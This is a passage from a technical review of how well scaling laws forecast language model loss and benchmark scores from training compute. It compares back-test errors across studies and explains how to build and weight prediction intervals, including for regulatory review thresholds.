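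These forecasts are good, but "within one percent" makes them sound more precise than they are, and far better than a benchmark forecast that is off by several points. Loss changes very little over this range, falling by only 3.5% across the five models while compute rises 24-fold. Judging by the slope of the predicted losses, the 0.66% error for the smallest model is equivalent to changing its compute by a factor of about 1.7, and the 0.22% error for the largest is equivalent to a factor of about 1.3.

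The forecasts were accurate even though the data did not determine the loss floor. Uslu and colleagues found that floors from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well, but the measured losses were all above 0.75, so the choice of floor did not yet make much difference.

Models with lower loss also performed better after the researchers fine-tuned them for two standard physics tasks. But the one-percent figure applies only to the loss, and the researchers caution that loss alone may not predict performance on new physics questions.

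### Why controlled series do better

The next table compares the main results. Distance is again the target's compute divided by that of the largest fitted model.

| Study | Data | Target | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Published models | Aggregate benchmark scores | Up to 10× | 6 points on average |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Published models | Six benchmarks, frontier models | Next group by release date | RMSE of 11.9 points from compute; 8.2–19.7 across all routes |
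| Krajewski and colleagues | Controlled series | Twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7× | Below 3 points on average |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | Controlled series | GSM8K pass rate | Up to about 100× | About 10% of −ln S for 1 or 100 attempts |
| Gadre and colleagues | Controlled series | Average of 17 tasks | 24× | Within 1 point |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Controlled series | Eight benchmarks | 80× and 200× | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average; up to 11 on one task |
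| *Meta Models* | Controlled series | Loss | 333× | 0.032 nats |
| Uslu and colleagues | Controlled series, particle physics | Loss | Up to 113× | At most 0.66% |

Bhagia and colleagues had smaller errors when extrapolating to 80 to 200 times the compute than Epoch had when extrapolating across a factor of ten. The distance extrapolated therefore can't be the main reason that forecasts for published models are worse. A more likely explanation is that published models vary widely in efficiency, as Mertens and colleagues found, while models in a controlled series with a single training recipe vary little.

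The targets are also easier to predict. Loss changes smoothly with compute, and averages over many tasks hide some of the errors on individual tasks. Researchers running a controlled series often choose tasks on which small models already make progress, whereas a forecaster may care most about a test that current models almost completely fail.

These targets also differ somewhat from the models people use. Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores at the end of the first training stage, before the developers switched to a final stage with different data. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can raise scores further. To forecast the finished model's scores, a developer also has to predict the effects of these later steps.

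Even in a controlled series, forecast error depends on the formula. In the Delphi test, the uncorrected Chinchilla-type law missed the seven larger runs by an average of 0.149 nats, 16 times the error of the corrected version. *Practical Scaling Laws* tests several formulas on seven large runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of 400 smaller ones. Its own formula did about as well as one designed for that dataset and substantially better than Chinchilla's, even over this short extrapolation.

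A developer planning a larger training run with the same recipe can reasonably expect errors like those in the controlled series, at least on similar tasks. The errors found by Epoch and by Pimpale and colleagues are a better starting point for an outsider forecasting another company's next model. Even those may underestimate the error if the new model uses new methods, as reasoning models did.

### Back-tests above 10²⁵ FLOP

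There appears to be no 2026 back-test that withholds language models above 10²⁵ FLOP and predicts their benchmark scores from training compute. The 2026 tests described here all use much smaller models, the largest of which is the Delphi run at 10²³ FLOP. The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B, both above 10²⁵ FLOP, are from 2023 and 2024, and each covers only a narrow set of results. Ruan and colleagues also checked their formulas on Llama 3.1 405B, but used its scores on other benchmarks instead of its compute. Cai and colleagues withheld ten models, nearly all of which fell inside their 95% intervals, but all ten were far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

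The closest 2026 study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, withholds models by release period. It fits a boundary that 98% of open-weight models should stay below, then checks it on models from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is fairly accurate, but a 2-point shortfall would mean that 4% of models exceed the boundary, twice the intended 2%.

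On MATH Lvl 5, a set of difficult competition problems, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than intended. The researchers then evaluated 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, and MATH Lvl 5 was again the main exception. Its boundary had risen mostly at high compute, the range that matters most for forecasting larger models.

This test provides little evidence about extrapolation in compute, because the researchers deliberately checked each boundary only where the old and new models had similar amounts of compute. They also fitted a curve to closed frontier models' scores on the science test GPQA Diamond, but didn't hold out any of those models to test the curve.

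Nobody has done more, probably mainly because closed models lack compute figures. Open-weight models are easier to use, and all those audited in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* have a compute estimate. But according to the audit, disclosure depends on the developer, the type of release and the date, so the missing figures shouldn't be treated as random. Errors measured only on open models could therefore understate or overstate the errors for closed ones.

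## How wide a prediction interval should be

Without back-tests above 10²⁵ FLOP, the width of an interval for the next frontier model has to come from statistical formulas, from resampling the existing data, or from forecast errors on smaller models. These methods give rather different widths.

### The interval for a straight-line fit

For a straight line through n models, the 95% confidence interval at log compute x₀ is

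ŷ ± t × s × √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

and the 95% prediction interval is

ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here ŷ is the height of the line at x₀, s is the residual spread, and x̄ and Sxx are defined as in the leverage formula. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For ten models it is 2.31 instead of the normal distribution's 1.96, because so few models give only a rough estimate of s. The extra 1 under the second root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line.

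In the ten-model example, the forecast for 10²⁷ FLOP lies one order of magnitude beyond the largest model, and the distance term (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx is 3.8²/12.6, or 1.15. The calculation assumes an s of 0.5 logits, roughly what the 41-fold efficiency gap in the data of Mertens and colleagues implies, and a central forecast of one logit, or 73%. The 95% confidence interval is ±1.29 logits, from 43% to 91%. The 95% prediction interval is ±1.73 logits, from 33% to 94%, and the 90% prediction interval still runs from 40% to 92%.

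If scores rise by 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, 1.73 logits correspond to a 2.2 order-of-magnitude difference in compute. The new model could therefore plausibly score like a typical model trained with 150 times more compute, or 150 times less.

Uncertainty about the slope contributes 51% of the forecast variance, the new model's own scatter around the line 45%, and uncertainty about the line's overall height 4%. The next table keeps the central forecast and the residual spread fixed and changes only which models are in the fit.

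| Models in the fit | 95% prediction interval at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| The nine smaller models only | 15–98% |
| All ten | 33–94% |
| All ten and a second model at 10²⁶ FLOP | 38–92% |
| Unlimited data | 51–88% |

Adding one large model to the data narrows the interval by 22 points. Unlimited further data would narrow it by only another 24, because half a logit of scatter corresponds to a wide range of scores in the middle of the scale.

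### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the line has the right shape, that the compute figures are exact, and that the models are independent draws from the same population as the next model. These examples, most of them from earlier calculations, show how far off the forecast for 10²⁷ FLOP can be when an assumption fails.

| Omitted source of error | Example | Effect on the forecast |
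|---|---|---|
| Wrong curve | Beyond 10²⁶ FLOP the slope is 0.47, the estimate for large models, instead of 0.79 | 0.32 logits too high |
| Error in compute | The largest model's recorded compute is ten times the true value | 0.65 logits too low |
| Dependence within families | One developer made the two largest models, and its methods add half a logit | 0.64 logits too high for other developers |
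| Changed training method | The next model needs only a tenth of the compute for the same performance | 0.79 logits too low |

A wrong curve can also have a narrow interval. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving the loss floor out of a power law can make the fitted exponent less than half its correct value. An interval around that exponent reflects only how precisely the data determine it for the chosen curve, and doesn't include the error from omitting the floor.

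Published error bars may also cover less than readers expect. Barkeshli and colleagues summarize each set of fits by the average exponent and the standard deviation across fits. They note that this standard deviation excludes the confidence interval of each fit, which they report separately.

The amount of scatter depends on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, Mertens and colleagues find a 186-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. If efficiency is roughly log-normal, its standard deviation is 0.89 orders of magnitude of compute on MATH Level 5 and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro. Using the MMLU-Pro figure for a MATH Level 5 forecast would therefore understate the scatter by almost 30%. Analysts also tend to choose benchmarks with smooth trends, which makes the residuals look smaller than they would on a benchmark chosen for its importance.

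Suppose these sources together add an independent error with a standard deviation of half a logit. The 95% prediction interval at 10²⁷ FLOP then grows from 33–94% to 25–96%, which is only 20% wider in logits because the variances of independent errors add, rather than their standard deviations. However, some of the errors are systematic. New training methods usually raise scores, so allowing for them should move the centre of the forecast as well as its limits.

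### Resampling models, families and questions

A bootstrap needs no formula like the ones above, but the uncertainty its interval covers depends on whether the analyst resamples models, whole model families or test questions.

Resampling individual models shows how much the curve depends on which models are in the dataset. *Practical Scaling Laws* uses this method when fitting its eight-parameter formula to the Chinchilla data and gets a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1.88 for the loss floor. That interval is wide enough to show how little the data determine the value, unlike the published Chinchilla interval.

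Bootstrapping by drawing single models works less well when there are few large models. In the ten-model example, about 35% of the resampled datasets (0.9¹⁰) lack the largest model, so their forecasts extrapolate three orders of magnitude instead of one. In the other 65%, that model appears one or more times, always with the same score. The bootstrap distribution therefore mixes forecasts from two quite different problems, and it contains no information about how a second model of that size would score.

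Refitted curves give only a confidence interval for the curve, so the analyst still has to add the scatter of individual models' scores around the curve to each forecast. Raw residuals understate that scatter for models with high leverage (h), and dividing each residual by √(1 − h) corrects for this.

When models in a family share data and methods, it is better to resample whole families or developers than individual models, so that any shared advantage is included or left out together. The clustered standard error of 0.19 that Mertens and colleagues report for their slope serves a similar purpose. In their data, the 95th percentile of compute is 1,321 times the 5th, so 809 independent models would give a standard error of only about 0.04, even if they scattered around the fitted line by a full logit. The clustered error is more credible, but it also becomes unreliable when only two or three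 developers have models at the top of the compute range.

Resampling the test questions measures how much the scores depend on which questions the test contains. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. It compares two formulas on 200 resampled sets of test images, using the same sets for both so that an easy or hard set affects both alike.

The choice of test questions usually accounts for little of the error in forecasting a new model's score. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 73% has a standard error of 1.4 points, or 0.07 logits. If individual models scatter with a standard deviation of half a logit, the variance from question sampling is about 2% of the scatter variance. A 95% interval based only on resampled questions would be about ±3 points. That width would suit an estimate of how well an existing model knows a subject, but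 it is far too narrow for a model that has not been trained yet.

An analyst can combine the three by drawing families, then models within them, then questions. If each model was trained only once, this still doesn't measure how much results vary between repeated training runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* uses an earlier dataset in which 18 of 232 combinations of model size and data have more than one run. The losses from repeated runs are usually close, with a median spread of 0.027 nats, but in three combinations they differ by 0.17 to 0.36 nats, as much as a typical forecast error on that dataset. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford a second run.

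### Intervals from past forecast errors

Another approach is to base the interval's width on the errors of similar past forecasts. These errors have to come from models withheld from the fit. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that earlier forecasting studies found that intervals built from the residuals of a fit are too narrow.

If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the prediction, or about 2.06 times the mean absolute error. Epoch AI's average error of 6 points for aggregate scores therefore implies a 90% interval of about ±12 points. The same calculation for the other back-tests gives the following intervals.

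| Forecasts | Typical error | Implied 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, up to 6.7 times the compute, same recipe | 2.0 points on average | ±4 points |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 200 times the compute, same recipe | 4.2 points on average | ±9 points |
| Epoch AI, published models, aggregate scores | 6 points on average | ±12 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues, direct forecasts from compute, single benchmarks | RMSE of 11.9 points | ±20 points |

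The last row is probably the best starting point for an outsider forecasting one benchmark score, if the forecast is near the middle of the scale and no more than about an order of magnitude beyond the data. For scores around 50%, an RMSE of 11.9 points is close to half a logit, the scatter assumed above. The ten-model formula gives a wider 90% interval, 40–92%, because its slope depends heavily on one model. Near a ceiling, it is better to convert the past errors to logits first, because a forecast of 90% ± 20 points includes scores above 100%.

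Large errors can be more common than a normal distribution implies. If errors instead follow a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much fatter tails, and the average error stays at 6 points, the 90% interval barely changes, from ±12.4 to ±12.8 points. But the 95% interval grows from ±15 to ±17 and the 99% interval from ±19 to ±32. Fat tails therefore matter most to users who worry about rare, large errors, and a handful of past errors provides almost no evidence of how fat the tails are.

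Conformal prediction does not assume that errors follow a particular distribution. The analyst sorts the sizes of n past errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the half-width of a 90% interval. With nine errors, this is the largest. With fewer than nine, no past error is large enough to guarantee 90% coverage. A 95% interval needs at least 19 errors.

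Bhagia and colleagues' largest error across eight benchmarks for their 13-billion-parameter model is 11.1 points, so an interval of ±11.1 points would have a guaranteed coverage of 8/9, or 89%, for a ninth benchmark. The normal calculation gave ±9 points from the same errors, and two of the eight fall outside that range. Uslu and colleagues withheld five models in their particle-physics study, so their largest error, 0.66%, supports at most an 83% interval.

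The guaranteed coverage is an average over many possible sets of past errors. With nine errors, there is a 13% chance that the interval they produce has a true coverage below 80%. More past errors make the coverage more dependable, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence.

More seriously, the method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the future error is no more likely than any past one to be the largest. An error at three times the largest fitted compute doesn't represent one at thirty times. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, the fitted formulas predicted impossible accuracies, below 0% or above 100%, only when the withheld models were the smallest or largest, so errors from the middle of the range would not have revealed the problem.

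To save data, *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Neural Networks Using Cross Validation* (2020) uses the errors from cross-validation, in which every observation is withheld once, and recommends this method for small datasets. These errors are too small for a compute forecast. In the ten-model example they are 0.59 logits, while the standard error for a prediction at 10²⁷ FLOP is 0.75.

A better method is to fit the curve without the largest models, repeat this with different compute limits, and keep only the errors from predictions that extrapolate about as far as the planned forecast. Krajewski and colleagues varied the limit and found that their power law was generally more robust than the broken power law, although the broken law sometimes did better. Varying the limit gives more error measurements, but they involve many of the same models, so nine of them provide less information than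 nine independent ones.

Even a formula with a good record can fail on new data. The formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* had the smallest median error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests, and the paper cites the two exceptions as a reason to add conformal intervals to any fitted curve.

### A model in which errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond's method for forecasting technology costs is one of the best-tested examples of basing intervals on past errors. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock. These shocks accumulate, whereas the scatter around a regression line is the same size however far the line is extended.

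If the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from accumulated shocks, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. The factor in front allows for estimating the variance from only a few years of data. When m is 5, this factor is 2, and the typical error is 1.5 times as large at two years as at one, 2.9 times at five and 5 times at ten.

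Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules and many chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, starting from every possible past date and using only the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with how far ahead the forecast was, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected.

The likely reason is that the shocks in successive years are related, so a bad year tends to follow a bad year. They added one parameter for this, the same for all technologies, and chose its value to match the observed errors. The errors then closely followed a Student distribution. Because they used the errors to set this parameter, the match between the predicted and observed overall size of the errors is not an independent test. They also kept only technologies that improved by a statistically significant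 amount over the whole period, which a forecaster in the middle of the period could not have known.

The same reasoning could apply to frontier models if each tenfold increase in compute, or each model generation, brings new methods that later models keep. An error in one step would then carry over to the next. In the ten-model regression, extending the forecast from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP widens the prediction interval by only 14%, from ±1.73 to ±1.97 logits. Under the random walk with an m of 5, going from one step to two widens the interval by 53%. An outsider's ±20 points at one order of magnitude would become about ±30 at two, too wide to be very informative for a score near the middle of the scale.

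Lasting changes in method accumulate, unlike differences specific to one model, such as an unlucky choice of data. There is little evidence on which pattern fits benchmark scores better. A forecaster working two or more orders of magnitude beyond the data should probably calculate an interval for each pattern and use the wider one.

### Averaging over curves

When several curves fit about equally well, the analyst can average their forecasts instead of choosing one. The variance of the combined forecast is the average variance of the individual curves' forecasts plus the variance between their central forecasts.

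For example, the four curves that passed through scores of 30% and 45% can be weighted equally, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. At 10²⁷ FLOP, two orders of magnitude beyond the data, their average forecast is 71%. The curves' forecasts have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, which raises the total standard deviation from 10 to 11. At 10²⁸, the disagreement raises it to 13. Averaging therefore widens the interval only slightly near the data, where the curves agree, and more at greater distances.

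The weights are harder to justify. A common choice is to make each curve's weight proportional to e^(−BIC/2). With ten models and two curves of equal complexity, a curve whose sum of squared residuals is 20% smaller gets three times the weight of the other. A difference of that size can easily arise by chance, and it reflects only how well the curves fit the existing data. Giving equal weight to every curve that fits acceptably is often more sensible.

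*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* trains a neural network on artificial curves drawn from a prior distribution of plausible shapes. The network learns to predict a range of continuations for a real curve. The researchers argue that relying on a single estimate is too risky when deciding whether to spend more on training.

Averaging forecasts from several curves accounts only for possibilities included in at least one of them. If every curve assumes the old training method, or leaves out the ceiling that faulty questions put on scores, the combined interval misses the same outcomes as the individual ones. The average can also be a poor summary when the curves fall into separate groups. If half predict 65% and half predict 90%, showing both groups is more useful than giving a central forecast of 77.5%, which none of the curves supports.

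### Published coverage checks

There is little evidence on whether the intervals for compute-based forecasts are wide enough, partly because most such forecasts have no intervals. Cai and colleagues note that earlier predictions of benchmark scores from compute were single values. Their own intervals did well on ten withheld models, but only for new members of known families.

We found no published coverage check for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a check would be hard to carry out because estimating a coverage of 90% to within 5 percentage points either way takes about 140 independent outcomes, and only about eight models of that size have reliable compute figures.

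Testing each model on several benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because a model that does better than expected on one benchmark will probably do so on others. Eight models and ten benchmarks give 80 outcomes, but if the correlation between errors of the same model is 0.5, these provide only about as much information as 15 independent ones. That might be enough to reveal intervals that are much too narrow, but not to show that a 90% interval contains 90% of outcomes.

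A stated coverage of 90% or 95% for the largest models is mostly an assumption carried over from smaller ones. Forecasters could provide better evidence of actual coverage by recording their intervals, and the compute figure they used, before a model's release.

### Are wide intervals useful?

One objection to intervals that reflect the full uncertainty is that they are too wide to be useful. A developer deciding whether to pay for a training run learns little from a range of 33–94%. The objection to narrower intervals is that they encourage people to commit money or relax safeguards based on precision that the data don't support.

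The interval score, a standard measure in forecasting, penalizes both width and misses. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, and lower is better. If errors are normal, an interval half as wide as it should be scores on average 52% worse than the correct one, and an interval twice as wide as it should be scores 60% worse. By this measure, excessive caution is about as bad as overconfidence. In real decisions the two are seldom equally harmful, and how harmful each is depends on who is deciding.

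For many decisions, the probability of passing a particular score is more useful than an interval. With a straight-line fit, the probability that a new model's score exceeds S* is

P = 1 − F((logit(S*) − ŷ) / (s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)))

where F is the cumulative Student distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Suppose a regulator considers a score above 80% on some test of dangerous knowledge a reason for closer review. With the ten-model example and a slope of 0.79, the probabilities are as follows. The last column adds the extra half logit for sources of error that the formula omits.

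| Training compute (FLOP) | Central forecast | Chance of exceeding 80% | With extra uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 36% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10²⁶ | 55% | 6% | 10% |
| 10²⁷ | 73% | 31% | 34% |
| 10²⁸ | 86% | 68% | 65% |

The regulator then has to decide what probability justifies a review. If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, a review is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In this example, that happens at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or at 10²⁶ FLOP with the extra uncertainty. A regulator who relied only on the central curve would wait until the curve reached the 80% limit, at about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Half of the models at that scale would exceed the limit.

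A wide interval can therefore support a clear decision, and here greater uncertainty is a reason to begin reviews at lower compute. For a developer who wants to be 90% sure of exceeding 80% before paying for a run, greater uncertainty instead raises the compute required. By the same formula, the developer would need about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the regulator's threshold. An extrapolation that far beyond the data isn't credible, but it does give the developer a reason to train an intermediate model first.

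Farmer and Lafond similarly gave a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, and showed how to calculate the chance that one technology becomes cheaper than another. In the ten-model example, the same kind of comparison gives an 85% chance that a new model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP outscores a new one trained with 10²⁶. The ranking is more certain than either model's score because an error in the height of the line affects both scores equally. A rule based on compute would have a 15% chance of ranking the two models in the wrong order.

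Small probabilities need the most caution. The extra half logit raises the chance at 10²⁷ FLOP only from 31% to 34%, but it more than triples the chance at 10²⁵ FLOP, from 0.5% to 1.7%. A regulator who exempts smaller models because their risk is "below 1%" is relying on the tail of the error distribution, which past forecasts have hardly tested. Directly testing a sample of the exempt models would make the exemption safer.
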